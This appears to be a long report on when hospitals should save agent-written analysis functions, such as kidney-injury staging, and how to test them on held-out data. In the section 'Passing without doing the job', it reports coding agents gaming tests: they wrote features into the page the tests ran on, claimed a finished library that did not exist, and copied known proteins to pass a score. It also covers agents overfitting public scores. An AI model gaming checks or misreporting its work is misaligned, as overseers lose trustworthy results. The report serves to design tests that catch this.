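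The libraries hardly affected correctness. Programs passed 86.6% of their tests with the best agent-written libraries, 85.4% with the human-written ones and 86.4% with no library. But the libraries made the programs simpler. On a scale where 100 means as simple as an expert's solution, programs scored 64.5 with the best agent-written libraries and 46.3 without a library. Simpler programs are easier to oversee because a reviewer has less code to read. Solving a problem cost $0.174 with the best agent-written libraries and $0.098 without a library, probably in part because the agents had instructions to read the documentation. Writing a library cost another $9.62 on average.

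Agents also rebuilt much of what they already had. In one set of 180 solutions, 41% of the lines that rebuilt functionality duplicated something that was already in the library but was hidden or broken. Of the cases where solutions were longer than necessary, Orlanski and colleagues attributed 64% to functions that were too rigid or needed too much code to use, and only 14% to missing features. A kidney-staging function that returns only the highest stage would be too rigid in this way. To find when the patient reached stage 2, the agent would have to start again from the creatinine values, and might choose a different baseline.

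The prompt also affects whether an agent uses a library. Given a human-written library and a brief instruction to use it, one model didn't open the library in 24% of trials. It also tended to search for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't know about.

Agents could solve these problems without a library. They can't work out a hospital's local definitions from general programming knowledge, so a library might still improve correctness on clinical questions, even though it didn't here. But the result does suggest that a library adds little when the agent already knows how to do the job.

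Most code that agents write for themselves may not be worth saving. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a command line and a folder for its files, then set it 105 desktop tasks. The agent created 776 executable files and ran only 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once. Even this may overstate reuse, because rerunning a script after fixing it could count as a second use. Each repeat use was also within a single task, so the figures don't measure how many files would have been useful in a later one.

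When Lu and colleagues barred the agent from working with files directly, its average score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. The drop doesn't measure the value of saved code alone, because the ban covered all file changes by command, including document edits, which the agent then had to make through the applications' windows and menus. The file counts do suggest that an agent should not save every script it writes. A hospital could wait until the same question has come up several times before considering a function for it.

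### How many uses repay the cost

A saved function repays its cost when the total saving equals what the hospital has spent on it:

```
uses needed = (building + testing + upkeep) / saving per use
```

The saving per use is the cost of answering a question with fresh code minus the cost of answering it with the function. If the saving is zero or negative, no amount of use will recover the cost of building the function. In the programming benchmark, the mean cost per problem was higher with a library than without one, so the average saving was negative.

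CodeClinic's figures allow a rough calculation for building alone:

```
building one function    20 GPU-hours            = 72,000 seconds
fresh code               114 GPU-hours / 56,700  = 7.24 seconds per question
saving                   23% of 7.24             = 1.66 seconds per question
uses needed              72,000 / 1.66           = about 43,000 per function
whole library            63 functions            = about 2.7 million
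```

A hospital that asked 50 questions a day about kidney injury would take about 2.4 years to reach 43,000.

The calculation mixes figures from two models. The building time and the time fresh code takes come from the model with 27 billion parameters, and the 23% is a saving in tokens on the model with four billion. Time per question on the smaller model fell by 19%, from 3.1 to 2.5 seconds. Using 19% instead would raise the total for the library to 3.2 million questions, and using 40%, the largest token saving that Ossowski and colleagues report, would lower it to 1.6 million. Even if the function reduced the time per answer to zero, it would have to answer about 10,000 questions to save as much time as it took to build.

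Testing a function is likely to cost far more than building it. In the running example, two specialists each read 1,000 patient records to provide the reference answers. At five minutes per record, that takes them 167 hours in total, or about $25,000 at $150 an hour. At $4 per GPU-hour, building the function costs $80, and each use saves about a fifth of a cent. These prices are illustrative, but at these rates the function would have to answer more than 13 million questions before the savings in computing covered the cost of the reference answers.

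Upkeep continues for as long as the hospital uses the function, so it helps to rewrite the formula in years:

```
years needed = (building + testing)
               / (saving per use × uses per year − upkeep per year)
```

At 50 questions a day, the kidney function would save about $34 of computing a year, which wouldn't pay for 15 minutes of a specialist's time. Upkeep can take much longer than that, even for a function whose purpose never changes. Cellpose's clean-up code has always filled holes in cell outlines and discarded very small outlines. Its developers wrote the first version in August 2020 and, according to the imaging study, are still changing it.

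A saved function must therefore justify itself by better or more consistent answers. The formula can include accuracy if the hospital puts a price on mistakes:

```
value per use = computing saved + cost of a wrong answer × reduction in error rate
```

If a wrong answer costs $20 of an analyst's time and the function reduces the error rate by 7 percentage points, roughly CodeClinic's overall gain, each use saves about $1.40. The function would repay the $25,000 after about 18,000 questions, or one year at 50 a day, not counting upkeep. With a 20-point reduction, it would take about 6,000 questions. But if the function is less accurate than fresh code, each use adds to the loss.

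A hospital also needs labelled records to measure the accuracy of fresh code, so it would be unfair to count all of the labelling as extra work for the saved function. The labels are more useful with a saved function, though, because the hospital can test the exact code that will run. Testing fresh code gives only the agent's average accuracy, and the next script it writes may still be wrong.

The value of consistency is harder to estimate because it depends on the job. In a monthly report, a small error that stays the same may do less harm than a larger one that comes and goes, because the hospital can still see whether the rate is rising. But making the same mistake for every patient doesn't help when the result is used to make a decision about one of them.

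### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to write **fresh code** for every question. This suits one-off questions and exploring unfamiliar data, where a function would be used too rarely to justify testing it. If the main risk is that the agent will pick the wrong definition, the hospital can include a written definition with each request. Ill and colleagues found that a written rule alone can bring an agent's results much closer to the reference. Providing one takes much less work than building a library and also makes the results more consistent, although the agent can still implement the rule differently each time.

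A hospital can also let the agent call **human-written functions only**. This makes sense for a small number of stable calculations that affect treatment, especially if experts have already written and used the code. They still need to test it, as the error in the public code for kidney staging shows. Human-prepared skills can also lower an agent's success rate, as they did on 13 of the 87 tasks in *SkillsBench*, for example by steering agents towards an unnecessarily complicated method. The agent also has to write new code for anything the experts' functions don't cover.

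In a third arrangement, people write **fixed calculations with a few choices left to the agent**. *LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a particle physics calculation that uses simulations to work out how the quarks inside a particle share its momentum. The analysis has several stages, from fitting the raw signals to extrapolating the final result, and ordinary programs do all the arithmetic. A plan file lists the inputs, methods and settings, and the system checks it against a set of rules before anything runs.

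Some settings depend on what the data look like, such as which part of a noisy signal to fit. For these, the program sends the language model a numerical summary, some guidance and the limits on its choice. The model must reply in a fixed format, and the program checks the reply before using it. In one step, for instance, the model suggests the distance at which to start fitting the tail of a signal, which must be at least 0.5 femtometres. If none of its suggestions fits well enough, the program asks again. After several failed attempts, the program uses the best fit available and adds a warning to the report.

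This makes the analysis easy to repeat. The same plan, data and software give the same result unless the model made a choice during the run, because it might choose differently next time. To reproduce such a run, the user has to copy the model's choices from the report into the plan. He et al. repeated four published analyses and obtained results consistent with the originals. This is good evidence that the system can carry out established analyses, but it doesn't yet show that the model would choose well when the answer is unknown.

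Some researchers argue that the main thing a general-purpose model lacks is access to a field's working practice, much of which exists only in research groups' internal code. Hospitals also have unwritten practices. For kidney injury, clinicians could write the staging arithmetic and three approved baseline rules. The agent could choose one of the rules and find the laboratory codes for creatinine. The program would reject codes with implausible values or unexpected units, and record each choice in the plan. For a monthly report, the hospital would fix the baseline rule so that the agent could not change it between months. The disadvantage is that experts have to build the system first, and the agent can't go beyond the options they allow.

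The fourth arrangement is **agent-written functions behind an acceptance test**. It is most useful when a hospital needs many functions, expects to use them often and has reference answers it trusts. The imaging study met these conditions well because it had labelled images, a clear score and a narrow task. A hospital with no labelled cases would not meet them, even if its agent were very capable.

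A hospital can use different arrangements for different parts of the same job. For kidney injury, where agents have more trouble collecting the measurements than applying the staging rule, clinicians could write the short rule and let the agent write the longer code that finds creatinine values, converts their units and removes duplicates. An acceptance test would compare both the collected values and the final stages with the specialists' answers.

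| Job | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off question, or a first look at unfamiliar data | Fresh code | Too few uses to repay testing |
| A question that comes up a few times a year and has an agreed local definition | Fresh code with the definition written into the request | Improves consistency at little cost |
| A few stable scores that affect treatment | Human-written functions, tested locally | Mistakes are costly, and there is little code to write |
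| An established analysis with some settings that depend on the data | Fixed calculations with limited choices for the agent | Experts control the arithmetic, and the system records each choice |
| A monthly kidney-injury rate, with 1,000 labelled records | Agent-written function behind an acceptance test | Frequent use, a need for consistency and answers to test against |
| Image preparation or clean-up, with labelled images | Agent-written function behind an acceptance test | Every candidate gets a score |
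| Dozens of measurements to extract from one database | Agent-written functions, but only for those with labelled cases | Writing them all by hand would take experts too long |
| A frequent question with no trusted answers | Human-written function, or fresh code that a person checks each time | An acceptance test would have nothing reliable to compare with |

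## Testing a function on held-out data before it is saved

An acceptance test is useful only if bad functions tend to fail it. That depends mainly on how many patients the test includes and how much the agent learns from its results. With 1,000 patient records that two specialists have staged, a hospital could test the kidney-injury function like this:

1. Set aside the 500 most recent patients for a final audit. From the rest, draw 100 at random for development and leave 400 for the acceptance test.
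2. Keep all of a patient's admissions in the same group.
3. Before the agent starts, write down the measure, the pass mark and any errors that rule a function out.
4. Store the acceptance and audit records where the agent cannot read them.
5. Allow a fixed number of submissions, such as 20. Answer each with only "pass" or "fail", and stop at the first pass.
6. Run the function that passed on the audit patients once, and report the result by subgroup and by severity of error.

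### Three groups of patients

The earlier example had 100 development records and 900 held-out ones. The hospital has to divide the 900 again, so that it can choose a function using some patients and get an unbiased estimate of its performance from the others. If the agent submits ten functions and one passes the acceptance test, it may have passed partly by luck, so its score on the patients used in that test tends to be too high.

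In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues tested a Google system that searches for better scientific code. One task was to correct for differences between batches of single-cell data. The system ran three separate searches, using a training set of 20,000 cells to improve the code. The researchers then used a validation set of the same size to choose one of the three results, and other datasets to score it.

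A patient's admissions resemble each other, so they should all go in either the development records or the acceptance records. If someone with chronic kidney disease appears in both, a special rule that fits them in the development records will also raise the function's score on the acceptance records. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents working on Quran recitation data, split its data by recording. The experimenters also removed the expected answers from the failure reports that the agents received, and scored the final programs themselves.

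A random split shows how the function would perform on more patients from the same months. If the laboratory changes its code for creatinine, a random split puts patients from before and after the change in every group, so the agent can write the function to handle both codes. Auditing on the most recent patients shows whether the function still works after changes that don't appear in the earlier data. The hospital should exclude from this audit any patients whose earlier admissions are in the other groups. A function meant for a second hospital also needs a separately scored audit there.

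The held-out data should include some patients for whom the correct answer is "unknown", for instance because they have no usable baseline. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse brain scans, included faulty inputs such as corrupted images in 12 of its 56 tasks. The agent had to report the problem rather than make up a result. These tasks also included sound data, so an agent could not score well by rejecting everything.

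### What a score of 90 out of 100 means

Suppose the acceptance test had only 100 patients and the function staged 90 of them correctly. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range of true accuracies that fit this score:

```
p = share correct, n = cases, z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                          = 0.885
margin = z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)        = 0.060

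interval: about 83% to 94%
```

A function that is truly 85% accurate therefore has a fair chance of passing. The binomial distribution puts it at about 10%. If the hospital tested 20 such functions, each on 100 new patients, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.90²⁰, or about 88%. A larger test makes this much less likely:

| Acceptance patients | Correct answers needed | 95% interval at that score | Chance that an 85% function passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
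|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 22% | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 10% | 88% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% | 0.2% | 4% |

The pass mark should be higher than the accuracy the hospital hopes to show. To put the whole interval above 90%, a function needs at least 96 correct out of 100, or 372 out of 400. A function with a true accuracy of 95% will get at least 96 out of 100 only 44% of the time, but at least 372 out of 400 about 97% of the time. Testing on more patients therefore makes good functions more likely to pass, as well as exposing bad ones.

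Many published tests are much smaller. Aygün and colleagues also gave their system integrals that a standard Python routine gets wrong. The system improved its code on 19 of them and then solved 17 of 19 others, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 69% to 97%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that changes to an agent raised its score by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is a net gain of two cases, although the authors argue that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. Their other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and they acknowledge that these could reveal little beyond gross failure.

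The hospital should choose the measure before the test, because choosing it afterwards gives the function extra chances to pass. It could count exact matches, matches within one stage, or only whether the function detected an injury. A function that fails on the first measure may pass on the third, and someone who has waited months for it will be tempted to decide that the third is the right one.

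### Testing again on the same patients

The 88% figure assumes 100 new patients for every candidate, but hospitals will usually reuse the same ones. Candidates then tend to be right and wrong about the same patients. If all 20 candidates were nearly identical, they would pass or fail together, and the chance that any passed would stay close to 10%.

An agent that gets feedback can raise the chance far above 88%. Suppose a function is right for 85 of the 100 patients, and the agent learns which 15 it got wrong. If the agent adds an exception that fits five of those 15 and almost nobody else, the score rises to 90%, but the accuracy on new patients is still about 85%. CodeClinic's rule of accepting the first development score of 90% has this weakness.

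The hospital has examined only 100 patients, however similar or different the candidates are. The twentieth score comes from the same patients as the first, so it adds no evidence about anyone else.

Repeated testing sometimes misleads agents in practice. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) rescored programs for ten contest problems on private tests the agents had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning their public scores rose while their private scores fell. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, and another lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

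In other settings, reusing validation data does little harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found that research agents' best strategies for training models were usually simple enough to describe in 32 tokens. A new agent that received only this description and the training data largely matched the original performance. A description this short can hold little information about quirks of the validation data. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

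A function that stages kidney injury could fall into either group. The staging rule is short, but the code that collects creatinine values can end up with many exceptions, each fitting only a few patients.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have long known that a held-out set becomes a less reliable test the more it is used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout*. They gave each case 10,000 random variables and one of two labels chosen at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst picked variables that seemed to correlate with the label in both the training and the held-out data, then combined them into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, because the analyst had already used those data to select the variables.

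Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For the kidney function, it would work like this:

```
compare the development score with the acceptance score
if the gap is below a threshold (such as 4 points, plus random noise):
    return the development score
otherwise:
    return the acceptance score plus random noise
    reduce the budget by 1, and stop answering when it reaches 0
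```

If a function scores 91% on the development patients and 90% on the acceptance patients, the agent gets back the 91% it already had, which shows only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 97% and 90%, the agent gets the acceptance score with noise added, which might be 90.6%, and the hospital uses up part of its budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It limits each patient's effect on the answers, so the agent can't use them to fit the function to particular people. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

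The method needs a lot of data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove how many held-out cases are enough. For a small budget, their condition comes to about

```
cases = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

B = budget, m = number of submissions,
τ = largest acceptable error, β = acceptable risk of exceeding it
```

For 20 submissions, a budget of 1, an error of up to 10 percentage points and a 5% risk, the proof requires 1.1 million held-out patients. That requirement is very conservative, since the experiment worked with 10,000 held-out cases, but the proof offers no guarantee for a set of 400.

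With a development set of only 100 patients, scores also vary by several points through chance alone. Even if a function had not overfitted and was 90% accurate in both groups, its two scores would differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time. Each such gap would use up budget.

The same paper describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the held-out data. It limits the total number of questions and the number of times the answer can be "yes". This suits an acceptance test, which checks whether the function has reached the pass mark.

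Suppose the agent may submit up to 20 functions and the hospital stops at the first pass. Before its fifth submission, the only feedback the agent can have received from the test is four fails. The acceptance patients therefore affect whether the agent reaches a fifth submission, but not what that function looks like. The same is true of every other submission. If each function is truly 85% accurate, the chance that any of them passes is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 400 patients and a pass mark of 360, that sum is 20 × 0.2%, or about 4%, even though every submission is tested on the same patients. With 100 patients, the sum is 20 × 10%, or 200%, so it sets no useful limit.

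Showing the agent exact scores would remove this protection. A test on 400 patients has 401 possible scores, so two submissions have 160,801 possible pairs of scores, and the agent could write a different third function for each pair.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method designed for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the team can't learn from small changes in score.

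The Ladder was tested against a simple attack in which the attacker submits random answers, keeps those that happen to score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the combination appeared much better than random guessing, although it did no better than chance on other cases. The Ladder's estimate stayed within the range expected from luck. On 1,785 real submissions to a competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

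The margin can be hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the cases on which two submissions differ. For the kidney function with 400 acceptance patients:

| New version compared with the best so far | Net gain | Gain needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 12 patients, gets 4 others wrong | 2.0 points | 1.0 point | Publish the new score |
| Corrects 7 patients, gets 5 others wrong | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | Repeat the old score |

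The paper calls this version largely heuristic. Its margin corresponds to a fairly weak significance test, and it doesn't correct for the number of attempts.

The Ladder gives no score for a submission that fails to improve on the best so far, so an agent can't tell how far it fell short. Halving the Ladder's guaranteed error also takes roughly eight times as many cases, whereas halving the error in an ordinary test of a single submission takes four times as many. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A hospital that gave five agents separate feedback from the same acceptance patients would face the same problem.

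Withholding scores seems to do little harm to the agents' work. Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. The researchers could also calculate how far the validation accuracy might be from the true accuracy. With 5,000 validation cases and up to 50 submissions, the margin was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 400 cases, the same formula gives margins of 8 and 17 points, which are too wide for most clinical purposes.

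*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents that repeatedly improve themselves. Its method, REUSE, limits what the agent learns from each evaluation and sets a total risk of error for the whole series of decisions. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final performance was comparable to that of the best alternatives.

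For a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients, pass-or-fail answers and a limit on submissions are probably enough. They need no added noise, and the risk is easy to calculate. The separate audit is still necessary, because a pass doesn't give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

### Rare errors and dangerous ones

The first draft of the kidney function classified patients with stable chronic kidney disease as severe acute cases if their creatinine was above 4.0 mg/dL. If this error affects one patient in 200, the chance that a test of *n* patients includes at least one affected patient is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

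| The error affects | Chance of meeting it in 100 cases | Chance in 400 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | over 99% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 98% | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 87% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 2,995 |

The number of held-out cases needed for a test to be likely to encounter an error is roughly three divided by the error rate. Even if the test encounters the error, the function can still pass, because a wrong result for one patient out of 400 lowers the score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

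To deal with this, the hospital can list errors that rule out a function whatever its overall score, such as reporting "no injury" for a patient in stage 3. It can also collect difficult cases. If it finds 60 patients with stable chronic kidney disease and the function stages all of them correctly, the error rate in that group is probably below 5%. The function's results on these patients need a separate score, since hand-picked patients don't represent the hospital's usual mix.

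An overall score can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose 60 of the 400 acceptance patients have chronic kidney disease. If a function correctly stages 40 of these patients and 320 of the other 340, it scores exactly 360 out of 400, but its accuracy is 67% for patients with kidney disease and 94% for the rest. With only 60 patients, the accuracy for the kidney disease group could be anywhere from 54% to 77%, but even 77% is far below the pass mark.

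The severity of errors matters just as much. Two functions might each get 40 of the 400 patients wrong, but one is always off by a single stage, while the other completely misses 12 of the 30 stage 3 patients. A table of the function's stages against the specialists' stages shows the difference. It also shows how little the test can establish about rare outcomes. A function that finds all 30 stage 3 patients might still miss nearly one in ten in future.

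### Gains that did not carry over

NIBench shows how much results can differ between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Zhong and colleagues split their 56 brain-imaging tasks into two similar halves. Five models worked on the first 28 tasks, and a language model that could not see the correct answers or scoring details turned the lessons from each model's attempts into written skills. After up to three rounds, the researchers chose the version of the skills that did best on these 28 tasks.

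The chosen skills raised the five models' scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.071 to 0.250 on the tasks they had learned from. On the other 28 tasks, the change ranged from −0.024 to +0.131. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most on the familiar tasks, from 0.726 to 0.976, so it would have looked like the greatest success if only those results had been reported. On the unfamiliar tasks, its score fell from 0.821 to 0.798.

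The fall of about 0.02 is less than the value of a single task, and each model had only one run per condition, so it is not good evidence that the skills did harm. The scores on familiar tasks are also somewhat inflated because the same tasks were used to choose which version to keep. Even so, three of the five models gained little or nothing on new tasks. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss, gained 0.131 and 0.117, so skills do sometimes transfer. By the third round, after more practice on the same tasks, these gains had shrunk to 0.095 and about 0.010.

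NIBench tested written skills, and its unfamiliar tasks were different analyses. A kidney-analysis function has the easier task of doing the same analysis for different patients. The size of the gap in NIBench therefore doesn't predict the gap for such a function, but the existence of a gap shows that the development score can't replace a held-out test.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether skills contained answers. They gave a model the task without any data or tools, both with and without the skills. If the model passed only with the skills, they assumed that the answer had leaked and did not score that version. This test could have caught the *SkillsBench* skill that listed what the checker would inspect.

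The benchmark also shows that scores can depend on whether a model has a written protocol for each analysis. Without one, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 0.994 to 0.949, and the scores of eight models with publicly available weights fell by an average of 0.38. If an agent must find and call the kidney function without detailed instructions, the hospital should test that separately from the function itself.

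### Passing without doing the job

A function can also pass a test that never runs it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable software library and checked the result with 222 tests. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Across 18 runs, some agents could run the tests while they worked but could not see the tests' code.

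In the six runs where agents did not have the tests, they built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. All but one of the 12 runs with the tests available passed 221 or 222. But in seven of these 12, the agent had written at least one of four main features directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent reported that it had completed the library when it had put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library.

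In half of these runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". One of the two agents ignored this in both runs where it used the tests. The experiment covers only one task and two agents, so it can't establish how common this behaviour is, but it shows that a hidden and accurate test can still measure the wrong piece of code.

The researchers confirmed their findings by disabling parts of the library. In one run, the score on column resizing stayed at 29 out of 29, so the library could not have been producing the correct results. In another, 12 of the 29 tests failed. A hospital can check a saved function the same way, by replacing it with one that returns nothing and repeating the acceptance test. If the score barely changes, an agent or another script is supplying the answers. A system like CodeClinic, which scores a function through a second agent,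 needs this check unless its test calls the function directly.

Code can also score well on a test by taking a shortcut. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild published biology tools from a description and training data. For a tool that generates new protein structures, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original's score, averaging about 100% in both versions of the task. However, its code returned structures from a table of known proteins instead of generating new ones, and 86% to 98% of its output was nearly identical to entries in a public database.

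Muthupandiyan and colleagues had kept the test data and scoring code on a separate system, but this did not prevent the shortcut, because the score measured whether a structure was physically plausible, and a known protein is. They discovered the shortcut through a second measure, which compared the output with known structures. Other measures raised doubts about two more attempts, both by Claude Opus 5, which had reached about 60% of the original tool's score. Almost none of their structures contained a beta sheet, a common protein shape found in 98 of the original tool's 100 structures.

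A function that only looked up stored patients in a table would fail a kidney test on new patients. But a function could also look up the discharge diagnosis instead of calculating a stage from creatinine. Like the baseline table that relies on discharge codes, it might do well on past patients, including all those in the audit, but not on patients still in hospital, who have no discharge diagnosis yet. The test should give the function only the data that would be available at the time of use.

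### Counting repairs and regressions

When a function replaces an older version or fresh code, the hospital also needs to know which patients' results changed. Suppose the old version staged 352 of 400 patients correctly and the new one stages 360 correctly. The new version could have gained those eight by correcting ten patients and getting two others wrong, or by correcting 48 and getting 40 others wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as ten to two would arise by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 46% for 48 to 40. In the second case, the new version would also give the wrong stage to 40 patients the old one had staged correctly.

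*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes skills and tests them by having an agent attempt each case with and without the skill. The system counts *repairs* (failures that become successes) and *regressions* (successes that become failures). It uses 70% of the available cases to write the skill and the rest to check it. After up to eight rounds, it takes the version with the best net gain and accepts it only if repairs exceed regressions by at least two cases or 5% of the cases checked, whichever is larger.

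The researchers then tested the accepted skills on separate cases, in 80 combinations of models and tasks. Accuracy rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5. Rejected skills count as no change. Some of them would have substantially reduced accuracy, including one that would have lowered a model's accuracy on programming problems from 25% to 16%.

Choosing the best version so far, rather than the latest, also mattered. By the eighth round, the latest version was on average 3.1 points worse than using no skill, while the best version so far was 8.1 points better. The 8.1-point gain is partly luck, because the same cases were used to choose the best version and to measure its gain.

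Some accepted skills still failed on new cases. One repaired 51 cases and broke 57. Another, for predicting the yield of chemical reactions, repaired three and broke ten, which cut accuracy from 43% to 20%. The system had only 30 cases for that task, which left about nine for checking. A skill could pass with a net gain of two cases among those nine, and it had up to eight chances to do so.

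## Checking a function when the right answers are not known

An acceptance test needs reference answers, and most research questions have none. If a researcher asks how many patients developed a kidney injury after taking a new antibiotic, no specialist has already worked out the number. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines an oracle as any mechanism that determines whether a program's output is correct. Without one, a hospital must rely on weaker checks, each of which reveals only some faults.

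### From running the code to repeating a published result

The weakest check is whether the function runs without an error. This catches misspelled column names and missing files, but the first draft of the kidney function would pass despite all its faults.

A *unit test* compares the function's result on a small invented case with an answer worked out by hand. *pyAKI* (Porschen, Ernsting and colleagues, 2025), an open-source program that stages kidney injury, has unit tests on artificial data for every part of its code, and they run again whenever the code changes. For the draft function, one test might be a patient whose creatinine rises from 1.1 to 1.4 mg/dL in 40 hours, which should give stage 1. If the draft used the arrival value as baseline, the rounding error would make it fail this test. But unit tests cover only the cases their author thought of. If an agent has misread the guideline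 and also writes the tests, they will probably contain the same misreading.

Simulated data with a planted answer can test the whole function. A program could create 1,000 artificial patients, give 300 of them an injury, and then add the defects of real records, such as duplicate results, mixed units and missing baselines. If the function finds only 240 of the 300, its developers can look up which ones it missed. They can also plant nothing, as Dwork and colleagues did with their random labels, so that any accuracy clearly above 50% must be false. A simulation can't reveal problems that its author left out. If the laboratory changed its code for creatinine in 2019 but the simulation uses one code throughout, a function that ignores the new code will still pass.

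Reproducing a published analysis avoids this problem because it uses real records. In the cirrhosis cohort described earlier, 23% of 4,733 patients had a kidney injury when the first value in hospital was used as the baseline. A function that applies the same baseline rule to the same records should find about 1,090 patients. A count of 700 would mean something is wrong, but a count of 1,090 may still include the wrong patients, since a function that misses 100 real cases and adds 100 false ones gives the same total. An agent with access to the published figure could also try different baseline rules until one matches, so the hospital should set the rule before making the comparison.

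### Rules the output must obey

Testers sometimes know how two answers should be related without knowing either answer. *Metamorphic testing*, which T.Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, uses such relationships to check a program. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a chosen way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that each relationship has to be defined only once and can then be checked on any number of automatically generated cases. A hospital could therefore test a function on all its patient records, not just the ones specialists have labelled.

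One rule for the kidney function is that converting the units must not change the stage. The test multiplies each creatinine value in mg/dL by 88.4 and changes the unit label to µmol/L. The threshold of 0.3 mg/dL becomes about 26.5 µmol/L. For the patient in the unit test, a function that has separate thresholds for the two units but no fix for rounding would give these results:

| Records | Arrival value | 40 hours later | Computed rise | Threshold | Result |
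|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mg/dL | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2999999999999998 | 0.3 | No injury |
| Converted, µmol/L | 97.24 | 123.76 | 26.52 | 26.5 | Stage 1 |

The results differ, so at least one is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which. The same test catches a function that ignores the unit label and so reads 123.76 as mg/dL and puts the patient in stage 3. The test can't catch an unsuitable baseline, because converting the units multiplies the peak and the baseline by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

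A second rule is that when a patient's latest creatinine value is also the highest, raising it alone must not lower the stage. Published staging tables make this rule easy to break. The table in Porschen and colleagues' paper gives stage 1 as a 1.5–1.9 fold increase and stage 2 as a 2–2.9 fold increase. An agent that copies these ranges literally leaves a gap between 1.9 and 2. Suppose a patient's creatinine climbs from 0.60 to 1.10 mg/dL over six days, never rising by 0.3 within 48 hours. The ratio is 1.83, which is stage 1. The test changes the last value to 1.17, the ratio becomes 1.95, and the function returns "no injury".

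A test can also delete everything recorded after a patient's second day and check that the stage for that day stays the same. A function that relies on discharge diagnoses would fail this test.

A broken rule can be a false alarm. Suppose the test rounds the converted values to whole numbers. A rise from 0.8 to 1.1 mg/dL, which is stage 1, becomes a rise from 71 to 97 µmol/L. The difference of 26 is below the stage 1 threshold, so the function correctly returns "no injury" for its input. False alarms are common when the method is used to test language models on text tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 937 violations, many of which were not real faults. It also reports that testing against known answers detects more faults, but someone has to label those answers first. Rules for numerical code are easier to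 state exactly, so they should raise fewer false alarms, but a function can satisfy every rule and still implement the wrong definition.

### A second implementation

Another option is to have someone else write the function from the same definition and compare the results. Any patient on whom the two versions disagree needs a closer look.

When two versions of a function give different results, often neither contains a mistake. *Toward the standardization of big datasets of urine output for AKI analysis* says that differing interpretations of the guidelines hinder diagnosis and research. pyAKI's validation took the baseline from the seven days before each measurement, while *Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* used the lowest value from the three months before admission. For the patient in the first example, the seven-day rule gives stage 1 and the three-month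 rule gives stage 2. The hospital has to choose between the rules, and comparing their results can't determine which is right.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Porschen and colleagues had three physicians stage 15 intensive-care patients for every hour of their stay, about 2,650 hours in all. This took the physicians about 16 hours and the program pyAKI 0.27 seconds. Two senior colleagues then reviewed both sets of labels without knowing which were which, and resolved the conflicts. Against the final labels, the physicians were right 97.7% of the time and pyAKI 100%.

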